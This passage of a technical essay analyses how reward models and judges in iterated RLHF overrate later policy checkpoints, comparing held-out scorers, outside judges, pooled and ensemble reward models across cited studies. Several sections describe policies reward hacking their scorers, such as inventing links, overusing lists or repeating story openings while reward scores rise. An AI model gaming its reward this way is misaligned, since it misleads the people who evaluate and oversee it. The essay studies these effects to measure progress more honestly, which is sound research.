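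By this estimate, the Judge became only slightly better at recognising quality but relied about a third less on style. If the Solver's answers became more elaborate over the iterations, the last Judge would overrate them less than the first Judge would, and so would show less recency bias.

The training pairs could have the opposite effect. The Challenger starts as the same model as the Solver and never trains to answer questions, so its answers may resemble those of an early Solver. Each such pair trains the Judge to score the current Solver higher. A 66% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.66 points, but when the same side is always labeled the winner, the lead has no limit. The Judge trains for only eight steps of 64 pairs each per iteration, which should keep the effect small. This is my inference from the method, and the experiments don't test it.

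Chu and colleagues measured progress with 14 outside benchmarks rather than by scoring earlier Solvers with later Judges. Separate language models judged the answers to open-ended tasks. The 4-billion-parameter Solver improved through all ten iterations. With a frozen Judge, it improved at a similar rate for about three iterations, then levelled off. It finished 1.66 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.44 points lower on open-ended ones. Updating the Judge therefore helped training, and the evidence does not depend on the Judge's own scores.

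### Reward models that learn from their own scores

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) update the reward model at every step of policy training. Their method, SAVE, gives the reward model a second output that estimates the current policy's average score on each prompt. Responses that score above this estimate become positive examples, and those below it negative ones. SAVE drops unclear cases, trains the reward model to separate the two groups further, and then trains the policy on the updated scores.

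SAVE modestly raised a reward model's average score on six benchmarks, from 76.0% to 76.7% with one policy and to 77.3% with a stronger one. Further training on a fixed set of preferences raised the average to 76.4%. A simpler variant of SAVE, which replaced the learned estimate with the average score of the sampled responses, lowered it to about 69%. A reward model that learns from its own judgements can therefore deteriorate quickly, so the newest version is not always the most accurate.

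SAVE's training signal contains no comparison between early and late policies. The responses in each update all come from the current policy, and the training losses depend on how far each response's score is above or below the estimate for its prompt. Adding the same constant to every score and every estimate in an update does not change the losses. For the same reason, the offset between rounds is undetermined when a team uses only same-round pairs. The reward model's average score could therefore rise during training without any evidence that the responses had improved.

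Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as an outside judge of their policies. In one experiment, they trained a fresh policy against the final reward model. With the stronger starting model, the new policy's length-controlled win rate against GPT-5.2 was 54.24%, compared with 51.68% for a policy trained against the original reward model. The final reward model was therefore a better training signal, at least according to GPT-4.1-mini. In the main experiments, they did not rescore earlier policies with the final reward model.

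### Training a scorer to prefer later outputs

A third system, *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), trains a language model both to answer questions and to write a rubric, a list of marking criteria, for each question. A small frozen judge scores answers using the rubric. To train the rubric writer, the researchers pair a current answer with one that the same model wrote earlier in training, typically 20 to 100 steps before, and label the current answer as better because it is newer. A rubric gets more reward the further the current answer scores above the older one.

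*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* used the same assumption, that the newer answer is better, to label pairs from before and after policy training. The reward here also depends on the size of the score gap, so when a newer answer is only slightly better, a rubric that gives it a huge lead gets a higher reward than one that gives it a small, accurate lead. When training has made an answer worse, the rubric writer is rewarded for scoring the newer answer higher anyway.

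This may do little harm when the criteria are specific. During training, the rubrics increasingly included expected answers, such as the correct maximum area in a geometry problem. If the expected answer is right, the judge should hold old and new solutions to the same standard. Criteria for advice or fiction leave the judge more room to reward whatever is typical of the latest outputs.

The trained rubrics reflected more than the newest model's habits. On health questions, they agreed with rankings based on experts' rubrics for 58.4% of pairs, compared with 53.0% for rubrics from the same model before training. Li and colleagues also found that their policy did better on twelve outside benchmarks than policies trained with several other methods. But the health comparison used responses from other models, so it doesn't show whether the rubrics overrate the policy's later answers, and the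 main experiments don't measure that bias either.

### Which results measure the bias directly

Of these results, only Anthropic's snapshot comparison measures the relevant error, because people and the preference model judged the same pairs of earlier and later outputs. It suggests that the preference model overrated later snapshots, but the snapshots all came from one run.

The other evidence is indirect. Meta's high win rates against ChatGPT suggest that its reward models favoured Meta's own model. The labels in EVOLM, and half of those in J-Zero, could train the scorer to favour later outputs, but the RM-Bench results suggest that J-Zero's last Judge would reward elaborate style less.

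A direct test across rounds might not need new training. If Chu and colleagues kept their ten Judges and the Solvers' benchmark answers, they could score all the answers with every Judge and compare those scores with the outside evaluations they already have.

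## Held-out reward models and outside judges

R_3 overrates π_3 partly because the team spent a whole round training π_3 to score well under R_3. One remedy is to score the checkpoints with something not used to train them, such as a second reward model trained on comparisons that the team set aside, or a judge from outside the project. How much this helps depends on whether the team holds out the prompts, the comparisons, the rounds that the comparisons came from, or the decisions that the scorer informs.

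### Prompts, comparisons, rounds and decisions

Scoring checkpoints on held-out prompts removes the advantage a policy gets from having trained on the same prompts. Bai and colleagues took many of their RL prompts from the comparisons that had trained the preference model, so a progress curve on those prompts would show answers to prompts the policy had trained on. New prompts don't correct the reward model's biases, however. If R_3 scores confident answers too highly, it will probably do so on new prompts too.

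Scoring with a second reward model trained on separate comparisons removes the effect of errors that the first one learned by chance. Suppose answers naming an expert happened to win slightly too often in R_3's data. R_3 learns to reward named experts, and π_3 learns to mention them. The second reward model's data probably doesn't contain the same chance pattern, so mentioning experts doesn't raise π_3's score. But if the annotators really favoured named experts, both reward models will learn to reward them.

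Holding out rounds controls for familiarity. To compare π_1 with π_3, a team could train a scorer only on comparisons of π_2's responses, so that neither checkpoint supplies training data. The scorer must extrapolate to both, and its errors may still differ between them, for example if π_3's responses resemble π_2's more than π_1's do. Its training data also contains no direct evidence about the between-round offset. Meta's usual test sets for *Llama 2* instead consisted of 1,000 comparisons held out from every batch, so they covered the same rounds as the training data.

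Even a scorer that is new to the prompts, comparisons and rounds can give inflated scores if the team uses it to choose which checkpoints go on the curve. Suppose ten candidates for π_3 are equally good and the team keeps the one with the highest score. That score will be too high on average, because the team has picked the candidate whose scoring error was most favorable. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses its outside judge, a model with 235 billion parameters, only at evaluation time. To avoid this inflation, a team would also have to choose its checkpoints, training length and settings without consulting the judge.

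### Anthropic's train and test preference models

In 2022 Anthropic tested what happens when a team holds out comparisons. The experiment went as follows:

1. Bai and colleagues took the comparisons from the first two stages of their project, about 140,000 in all, and split them in half.
2. They trained "train" preference models on one half and "test" preference models on the other, in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.
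3. They trained policies of the same seven sizes against the train preference models. In one experiment every policy used the largest train model, and in another each policy used a train model of its own size.
4. Throughout training, they scored every policy with all seven test models, which gave 49 combinations per experiment.

The train and test scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the train model gave the higher average. The two scores eventually diverged in every case, but larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones. Policies trained against small preference models ended up with poor scores from the 52-billion-parameter test model.

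The paper says that the test model does not suffer from the train model's overconfidence, because neither the policy nor the train model saw its data. That is too strong, and the same paper warns that the experiments are "not conclusive", since both models may share failures. We can see why from the earlier approximation for how training changes a scorer's average error. If A is the train model and B the test model, then

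gap between the two curves = [Var(e_A) − Cov(e_A, e_B)] / β

error remaining in B's curve = Cov(e_A, e_B) / β

Suppose the variance is 0.5 and the covariance is 0.3. The curves differ by 0.2/β, but B's curve is still too high by 0.3/β, since the gap reflects only the errors that the two models do not share.

Anthropic's two models could easily share errors because they learned from the same pool of crowdworkers and had both first trained on the same kind of comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. The crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with links that did not work. A policy that invented links could therefore have scored well under both models. On a test item about US elections, the team's preference models also scored a confident answer with subtle errors much higher than an honest admission of ignorance.

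Bai and colleagues used this design because human comparisons of snapshots are slow and expensive. When they later paid crowdworkers for some comparisons, the resulting Elo ratings rose less than the preference model had predicted.

### Why a random split keeps the recency bias

If a team splits its comparisons at random, each half has nearly the same mix of rounds as the whole. In Anthropic's case, about 46% of the helpfulness comparisons in either half would come from the base model and 54% from rejection sampling, with none from the later RLHF models. Any bias from this mix would affect the reward models trained on both halves.

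The same is true of the between-round offset, which same-round pairs do not determine in either half of the data. If the two reward models start from the same pretrained weights, they will probably learn similar offsets.

In the running example, the true qualities of the three checkpoints are 0, 0.6 and 0.8, and R_3 scores them 0, 0.5 and 1.4. A reward model trained on the held-out half might give 0, 0.5 and 1.2. This removes 0.2 points of the error in π_3's score, the part that came from training against R_3's accidental mistakes, but leaves 0.4 points. The team would see a small gap between the two curves and might conclude that the lower one was right.

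Halving the data also costs about one percentage point of accuracy, by Bai and colleagues' fit.

### Llama 2's general reward model

A scorer from a different source can avoid more of the shared errors. Meta's team worried that its reward scores for *Llama 2* might drift away from human preferences, so it also scored its models with a more general reward model trained on open datasets. The team had "not yet observed any such divergence" and suggested that retraining the reward models in each round might be helping to prevent it. The paper gives no figures for this check.

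The two scorers were not fully independent, because Meta had also included open datasets in the training data for its own reward models. They still differed a great deal, since the general model was not trained on Meta's 1.4 million comparisons.

That difference made the general model more independent but probably less accurate on Meta's outputs. The open datasets that Meta lists hold about 1.5 million comparisons, and 69% of them are single-turn examples from StackExchange, whereas Meta's own conversations averaged 3.9 turns. Two public reward models did poorly when Meta tested them on its helpfulness comparisons. SteamSHP-XL agreed with the annotators 52.8% of the time and Open Assistant's model 53.8%, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4 and 63.2% for Meta's own helpfulness model.

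A scorer this inaccurate can miss a large change. Suppose people prefer π_3's response to π_1's in 65% of pairs, and a scorer picks the response that people prefer with probability a, whichever checkpoint wrote it. The scorer then prefers π_3 in this share of pairs:

0.65a + 0.35(1 − a)

The measured win rate would be 54.0% at Meta's 63.2% accuracy and 51.1% at Open Assistant's 53.8%. To distinguish these rates from a tie by two standard errors, a team would need about 640 and 7,700 prompts, respectively. Meta's helpfulness curve used 584. Average scores contain more information than wins and losses, so fewer prompts may be enough, but failing to see a divergence with a weak scorer is little evidence that there is none.

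A reward model that fits the task poorly can also reverse a result. On Meta's safety comparisons, SteamSHP-XL agreed with the annotators 43.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Under the same assumptions, its scores would tend to fall as the chat model became safer.

### Outside checks that don't depend on taste

For some tasks, the outside check can be a set of rules. *SeekJudge* (2026) trains agents to operate a computer and judges every training attempt twice, once with the reward model that the policy trains against and once with the rule-based checks of OSWorld, a benchmark for such agents. If the rules are right, the error in the reward model's estimate of improvement is the increase in pass rate under the reward model minus the increase under the rules.

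Over 75 training steps, the pass rate rose more under each of three reward models than under the rules. Averaged across three applications, the excess was 4.2 points for SeekJudge's own reward model, 25.0 points for CUAJudge and 2.9 points for OS-Themis. OS-Themis was stricter than the rules throughout, with a pass rate 16.9 points below theirs at the start and 13.9 points below at the end. It still overstated the improvement, because its pass rate rose by 7.9 points while the pass rate under the rules rose by about 5. A strict scorer can therefore have a recency bias if it becomes less strict as the policy changes.

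Open-ended chat has no such rules, so teams usually turn to other language models.

### Three blind judges for EvoRS

EvoRS, the system in which Li and colleagues revise the scoring rules during training, is a good example of current practice. The team rated its final policies with GPT-5.6-Terra, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. The judges were not shown which method had produced a response or what reward it had received in training. For writing, they scored each response on five criteria chosen for the prompt. For roleplay, they read the whole dialogue and counted four kinds of flaws.

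Li and colleagues averaged the three judges' scores with equal weight, using only items that every judge had scored for every method. This left 994 of 1,000 writing tasks and 194 of 200 dialogues. On 100-point scales, EvoRS beat the untrained base model by 2.1 points on writing and 4.8 on roleplay, and it came first under every judge.

The judges disagreed about some of the other methods. These are their writing scores for the base model, for EvoRS, and for RLAIF, which trains against one fixed rubric:

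| Judge | Base model | RLAIF | EvoRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 49.8 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.6 | 63.4 | 63.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.2 | 56.5 | 57.2 |

DeepSeek's scores are 11 to 14 points higher than GPT-5.6's, but a constant difference would not change the shape of a progress curve. The more serious problem is that the model's score fell after RLAIF with GPT-5.6 as the judge and rose with the other two. A team with only one outside judge would have reported a gain or a loss depending on which judge it used. The three-judge average shows a gain of 1.4 points and hides this disagreement, so it's worth publishing each judge's scores as well.

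Style can still affect an outside judge's scores when the method's name is hidden. A judge that overvalues headings will overrate π_3 if π_3 uses more of them than π_1 did, even though nobody trained π_3 against that judge. This is quite likely if the team's own reward model also rewards headings, since that would explain why π_3 uses them.

Shared preferences are a particular concern when the judge is related to something in the training loop. In EvoRS, GPT-5.4 designed the changes to the reward system, and GPT-5.6-Terra was one of the final judges. If the two had similar preferences, we might expect GPT-5.6-Terra's scores to show an especially large gain for EvoRS over the base model. On writing, they showed the smallest gain of the three judges, 0.2 points, compared with 3.2 for DeepSeek and 2.9 for GLM. On roleplay, they showed the largest gain, but only by a small margin.

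Simple counts can show a decline that a judge's overall scores don't reflect. Li and colleagues also counted repeated five-word sequences in the roleplay dialogues and found 22.9% for the base model and 40.1% for RLER, a method that adds new criteria during training. DeepSeek nevertheless scored RLER 0.2 points above the base model.

For another check, the team read outputs from the base model, listed the tricks they contained, such as invented statistics, and froze the list before comparing methods. They then used a language model to detect those tricks in every method's outputs. Freezing the list stops researchers from tailoring it to the results, but a similar list could bias a progress curve. If π_3 has learned a trick that the base model never used, the list will not include it, and π_3 will appear to use fewer tricks than it does.

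### A gold rating for story writers

Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter scorer on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, froze it, and called it the gold evaluator. They used it to label another set of story pairs, trained smaller judges on those labels, and used the judges to train the story-writing policies. The gold evaluator rated the policies' stories throughout training but never supplied the reward directly.

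In one run, a policy with 4 billion parameters trained against a judge of the same size that reasoned before giving a verdict. Its ratings were:

| Training step | Gold Elo | Elo from the judge it trained against |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 803 | 1808 |
| 460 | 501 | 1971 |

The two columns have different zero points, so we should compare only the changes. The stories from step 460 would beat those from step 320 about 72% of the time by the training judge's ratings, but about 15% of the time by the gold ratings. A team that relied on the training judge would have kept the later checkpoint.

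The size of the fall is uncertain. The gold rating was still 577 at step 450 and dropped 76 points over the next ten steps, while another policy in the same comparison rose 128 points. The 803 is also the highest of about 47 ratings from that run, so it is probably partly due to luck. Even so, the 301-point fall is much larger than either ten-step change.

The gold evaluator was also not fully independent, because the smaller judges learned from its labels and all the models belong to the Qwen3 family. When the judges and the gold evaluator share a mistake, the policy can exploit it without lowering its gold ratings, so the stories might have got worse by more than those ratings show. On the other hand, the gold evaluator was trained on stories written by people and could be misjudging the late stories.

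Raychev and colleagues suggest that as stories become less like the training data, fine-tuned judges may revert to the preferences of the models they started from. They propose comparing the gold evaluator with the model it was fine-tuned from on the same early and late stories, but have not done so. Agreement between the two would not show which stories people prefer.

The study's main finding is that judges which answer immediately train better policies than judges which reason first. When a different judge, a larger Qwen3 model, compared the policies, those trained by the judges that answer immediately won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the finding.

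The gold ratings also did not reflect an obvious fault. In one run, 94% of the stories from the checkpoint with the highest gold rating began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories for one prompt cannot detect how often the policy repeats an opening, but a person who read ten of the stories would notice.

### How a held-out scorer wears out

A held-out scorer becomes less useful the more a team consults it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain why for ordinary test sets. A test set gives a valid estimate as long as the model does not depend on it. Once researchers use one result to decide what to try next, the next model depends on the test set, and they can gradually overfit to it.

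Their examples include using a test set to decide when to stop training. Meta did this for *Llama 2*, using scores on held-out prompts to decide when to end each PPO run. The policy never trained on those prompts, but they influenced which checkpoint Meta kept.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) gives the rates at which the error can grow. For k measurements on n test items, ignoring constants, the largest error is about

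√(log k / n) if the researchers fix all k measurements in advance

√(k / n) in the worst case if each measurement can depend on earlier results

With 1,000 prompts and 100 measurements on a scale from 0 to 1, these come to 0.07 and 0.32. Real test sets seem to remain much more reliable than in the worst case. The paper cites one with 50,000 items and hundreds of published results, and shows that having many possible answers per item gives some protection.

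Revealing less about the held-out results also helps. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout algorithm compares a result on the training data with the same result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with noise added. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) goes further and proposes returning only pass or fail, while keeping a second, untouched test set for any figures that the researchers publish.

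Short answers are safer because they allow fewer possible histories. If all the answers so far total k bits, there are at most 2^k possible histories, so an analysis that would give a misleading result with probability p on fresh data does so with probability at most 2^k × p. After 20 pass-or-fail answers, a risk of one in a billion grows to at most about one in a thousand. Twenty average scores with several decimal places would allow far more histories and give a much weaker guarantee.

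An RLHF team could use one held-out scorer for checks such as whether a candidate is at least 0.1 points better than the last release, and keep another for the published curve.

These guarantees cover only the random error from the choice of test items. They don't cover a reward model's biases, which stay the same when the team draws new prompts. Suppose that in every round the team chooses among ten equally good candidates, whose average errors under the held-out scorer have a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The highest-scoring candidate will typically be overrated by about 0.15 points. If every round restarts from π_0, each selected checkpoint is overrated by about the same amount, so the error cancels when checkpoints are compared. If each round continues from the previous winner and keeps the traits the scorer overrates, the errors add up. π_1 then scores 0.15 points too high and π_5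 scores 0.77 too high, so the curve overstates the gain between them by 0.62 points.

A scorer that never supplied a training reward can still acquire a recency bias if the team uses its scores to select checkpoints. To replace the scorer, the team needs new comparisons or a different judge, and then has to rescore every stored checkpoint.

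## Pooled and ensemble reward models

The newest reward model may have learned little about early checkpoints. A pooled reward model addresses this by training on comparisons from every round, often in equal shares. The newest model also has the chance errors of a single training run, which an ensemble addresses by combining several reward models' scores for each response.

### Safe RLHF's unified models

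In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues made the clearest published attempt to build one scorer for all rounds of training. They trained Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, for three rounds, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so each round had a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model that gives higher scores to more harmful responses. They also trained a "unified" reward model and cost model on comparisons balanced evenly across all three rounds. They used these unified models to compare the policies, but not to train any.

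| Test accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking pairs | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model, ranking pairs | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model, safe or harmful | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

The unified models scored lowest at ranking, but their scores aren't directly comparable with the others' because the test pairs differed. The unified models' test set mixed all three rounds in equal parts, while each of the other models was apparently tested on pairs from its own round, and difficulty varied between rounds. From the second round on, researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, which may be why accuracy at telling safe from harmful responses fell by 11 points between rounds 1 and 2.

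If the unified test set was an equal mix of the other three, the fair comparison for the unified model's 74% accuracy is the three reward models' average of 77.1%, which is 3.1 points higher. This gap would fit the earlier argument that no single set of parameters is best for every policy's responses, but the unified model may also have had fewer comparisons from each round to learn from. The 74% could also be an average of very different accuracies, such as 80% on round 1, 74% on round 2 and 68% on round 3.

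To compare the policies, Dai's team had all four models answer the same prompts and plotted each response's reward against its cost. About half of Alpaca's responses were on the harmful side of the plot. The first two rounds moved the responses towards safety, and the third moved them mainly towards higher reward. People and GPT-4 also compared the models' responses in pairs, which gave these Elo gains from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3:

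| | Human raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +364 | +245 |
| Harmlessness | +238 | +268 |

All the evaluators agree that the model became more helpful and less harmful, but the plots are much less informative about the size of the gains. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the human raters' 364 Elo points equal about 2.1 points of reward, and GPT-4's 245 equal about 1.4. A unified reward model that showed a rise of 2.1 would match the human raters but exceed GPT-4's estimate by 0.7, which is as large as the error in R_3's last step in the running example.

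The design could still favour recent policies in two ways. The unified models were trained on annotations from the same pool as the reward models used to train the policies, so they probably share some of those models' errors. The pool also contained no responses from the final policy, Beaver-v3, as is usual in iterated RLHF.

### What sets the gap between rounds

Equal shares prevent the largest batch from dominating, but they can waste a lot of data. If Meta had cut all fourteen of its Llama 2 batches to the size of the first, it would have used less than 6% of its comparisons. A team could instead give the early comparisons more weight, but then a few thousand noisy labels would have a large influence.

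Even a perfectly balanced pool of same-round pairs leaves the between-round offset open, as explained earlier. A common training penalty may then help to set it. Dai's team added the square of every score to the training loss, multiplied by 0.01, for the reward models of rounds 2 and 3. Suppose a pair's two scores are m + d/2 and m − d/2. Then

sum of squares = 2m² + d²/2

People's choices depend only on the difference d, so they don't affect the midpoint m. The penalty is smallest when m is zero. In a pool of same-round pairs, it therefore pushes each round's average score towards zero, which shrinks the measured progress between rounds. This effect is limited by how well the reward model can tell from the text which round a response came from. If the unified reward model was trained with this penalty, it may have understated the gains in helpfulness.

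The cost model has better evidence about the gap, because annotators also labelled each response safe or harmful on its own. Dai and colleagues treat such a label as a comparison with an imaginary response on the border between safe and harmful, whose cost is zero:

P(response is harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−cost))

These labels link the rounds without any cross-round pairs, but only if annotators keep the border in the same place in every round. On the evaluation prompts, annotators found 53.08% of Alpaca's responses harmful and only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. A team could do the same for helpfulness by asking whether each response is good enough to send to a user. Dai's annotators had 14 written categories of harm to help them keep the border fixed, though, and "good enough" is much vaguer.

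### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of combining old and new information. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In each of the four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

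The team varied the data for each new reward model:

- **Last batch:** only the newest comparisons.
- **Sampling:** a mixture from all the batches so far, no larger than one batch.
- **Concatenation:** all the comparisons so far.

It also varied the reward that the policy trained against:

- **Last model:** the newest reward model alone.
- **Mean:** the average score of all the reward models so far.
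- **Minimum:** the lowest of their scores.
- **Weight average:** one network whose parameters are the averages of theirs.

With policies restarted from π_0, concatenation had the highest gold scores of the three data strategies in round 4, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't tabulate the scores. The first round's policies fell below zero on the gold scale once their KL divergence passed about 200, while all three strategies stayed above zero in round 4. The improvements became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained under every method.

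By round 4, concatenation had four times as much data as the other two strategies, so its lead is not evidence that old comparisons are especially valuable. Comparing sampling with using only the last batch is fairer because those datasets were the same size, and sampling was only slightly better. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the quantity of data, which is also how Wolf's team explains it.

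Combining reward models helped less than concatenation. With the 70-million-parameter models, the mean reward was not significantly better than the last model alone, and averaging their weights performed about the same. With the larger models, the mean and the minimum improved the most and came close to concatenation by the fourth round.

Restarting each round's policy from π_0 was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the latest policy instead, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds 3 and 4, because policies that had overoptimised early did not recover.

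These experiments test which rewards train the best policy. The reported results don't include the newest reward model's scores for the earlier policies, so they don't measure recency bias.

The gold reward model also stayed the same in all four rounds, whereas real annotators' preferences may change. Suppose the first annotators added 0.2 points for an extra 100 words and the latest ones deduct 0.2 points. A reward model trained on equal shares of both groups' data would learn to ignore length, even though both groups care about it.

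### What averaging removes

In the running example, R_3 puts the gain from π_1 to π_3 at 1.4, while the true gain is 0.8, so it has a bias of 0.6. Suppose a team trains several copies of R_3 that differ only in their random seeds. Every copy has the bias of 0.6, and its estimate also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. For n copies,

noise in the average = 0.4 / √n

bias in the average = 0.6

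| Copies | Noise | Bias | Typical estimate, plus or minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.6 to 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.6 | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The range from one copy of the reward model is wide enough to include the true gain, but the range from five copies excludes it, so the ensemble makes the team more confident in a wrong answer.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that a policy trained against the average of n reward models approaches the one a perfect reward model would produce as n grows. The gap in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the models' errors average to zero, and the paper leaves systematic bias to future work.

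The noise may not be independent either. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth. If J judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, then

effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than 2. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives a similar upper limit on the accuracy of combined models. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a panel of four reward models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

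### Seeds, pretraining and shared mistakes

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five reward models trained on the same data. The models differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. As in the other simulations, a gold reward model supplied the labels, and in some runs the team flipped 25% of them to simulate disagreement among people.

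Coste's team combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. When the ensemble picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, the final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, or 75% higher with the flipped labels. With those labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the other two rules did not. In PPO training, those two rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent it.

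Results with human labels were less encouraging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The reward models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

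Ensembles whose members had different pretraining were the most useful. On a summarisation task, the best-of-n choices of such an ensemble beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining and 85.3% for the average single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries.

Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared some errors. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the helpfulness data, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's responses contained lists. Summaries doubled in length on one task, and on another they became shorter and lost their numbers. Eisenstein's team suggests that the members all extrapolate in the same wrong way when responses are far from the training data.

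A bias that every ensemble member shares can easily distort a progress curve. If every member scores responses with lists half a point too high, and the share of such responses rises from 8% to 50%, the bias adds 0.21 points to the curve, however many members the ensemble has.

Eisenstein and colleagues also evaluated the policies with PaLM-2, a language model that was not trained on the preference data. This evaluation detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did, which is a reason to be cautious about pooled scorers like Safe RLHF's, since they are trained on the same annotations as the reward models used to train the policies.

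*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result on school mathematics problems, where the answers are easy to check. A group of language models supplied the reward, which was smoother than with one evaluator. But late in training, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

Averaging the weights of several reward models takes less compute than running them as an ensemble. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model and averaged their parameters into a single network. A policy trained against this network won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against one ordinary reward model, as judged by a language model. Networks with different pretraining do not generally work when averaged, so the method can't use differences in pretraining, the kind of variety that helped most in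 Eisenstein's experiments.

Weight averaging has few advantages for a progress curve. Scoring stored responses with several reward models takes little compute, and a merged network gives only one score, which hides where the individual models disagreed. Ramé's team argues that averaging the weights keeps what the training runs have in common and weakens what each run memorised. This helps with mislabelled examples, but it would also keep a recency bias that every run learned.

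### Members from different rounds

Reward models from different rounds are more likely to have opposite errors, because each learned from different policies' responses and had a different policy trained against it. In the earlier invented table, R_1, R_2 and R_3 score π_3 above π_1 by 0.6, 1.1 and 1.4. Their average, 1.03, overstates the true gain by 0.23, while R_3 alone overstates it by 0.6.

The earlier approximation for training effects shows when this kind of cancellation should happen. Training against R_j changes a policy's average error under any scorer by the covariance of R_j's errors with the scorer's, divided by β. Suppose each reward model's errors have a variance of 0.5 and any two models' errors have a covariance of 0.2. If every round restarts from π_0, the average of the three models overrates each of π_1, π_2 and π_3 by

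(0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3β = 0.3/β

The errors are equal, so they cancel when the team compares these checkpoints. If each round continues from the previous policy, the effects add up, because π_3 has trained against all three reward models and π_1 against only one.

| Overstatement of π_3's lead over π_1 | R_3 alone | Average of R_1, R_2 and R_3 |
|---|---|---|
| Each round restarts from π_0 | 0.3/β | 0 |
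| Each round continues from the last policy | 0.7/β | 0.6/β |

An ensemble across rounds could therefore work well if the team restarts its policy, but would otherwise help very little. Even with restarts, the cancellation applies only to policies that have had at least one round of training, so the average still overstates their lead over π_0 by 0.3/β.

Real reward models will not be so symmetrical. If each one is trained on all the comparisons collected so far, R_2 and R_3 share more training data than R_1 and R_3. Averaging across rounds also would not remove a preference that all the annotators shared, such as one for confident answers.

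### One scale for all members

A team has to put the members' scores on one scale before averaging them. Suppose R_3's scores were three times as widely spread, so that its estimate of the gain was 4.2 instead of 1.4. A plain average with R_1's 0.6 would be 2.4, and 2.1 of that would come from R_3, so the ensemble would have nearly the same recency bias as R_3 alone.

One solution is to score a common reference set with every member, using equal numbers of stored responses from each checkpoint. If μ_j is member j's average score on this set and τ_j is the standard deviation of its scores, then

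aligned score = (R_j(response) − μ_j) / τ_j

As with a single reward model, the team must use the same μ_j and τ_j for every checkpoint. Otherwise, every checkpoint will average zero, and the members' averages will match perfectly but show no change across checkpoints.

Afrin and Shihab recommend estimating these constants on data the team uses for neither training nor the final evaluation. They also warn that replacing scores with ranks does not make them safe to average. Using the standard deviation as τ_j has a drawback too. If a reward model barely distinguishes between responses, its τ_j is small, and dividing by it magnifies the model's noise. If human comparisons are available, it is better to choose τ_j so that a one-point lead after scaling corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred.

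If one member has the wrong zero point, this only moves the whole curve up or down when the scores are averaged, but it can decide the result when the minimum or median is used. For example, if one member's scores are all three points lower than the others', the minimum will nearly always be that member's score. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that prompt-specific constants cause the same problem. For each prompt, a team can remove these constants by subtracting each member's average score across all the checkpoints' responses from that member's score for each response. This preserves the differences between checkpoints.

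Cautious rules such as the minimum also penalise whichever checkpoint is less familiar to the reward models, because they give lower scores to responses that the models disagree about. This makes sense in training, but it distorts a progress curve. Suppose π_1 and π_3 are equally good, and five members' scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 on each of π_1's responses and 0.3 on each of π_3's. With normally distributed errors, the minimum of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so π_1 loses 0.93 points and π_3 loses 0.35. The curve then shows a gain of 0.58 where there was none. Because the minimum creates a recency bias that no single member has, the mean is the better choice for a progress curve.

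### When disagreement is informative

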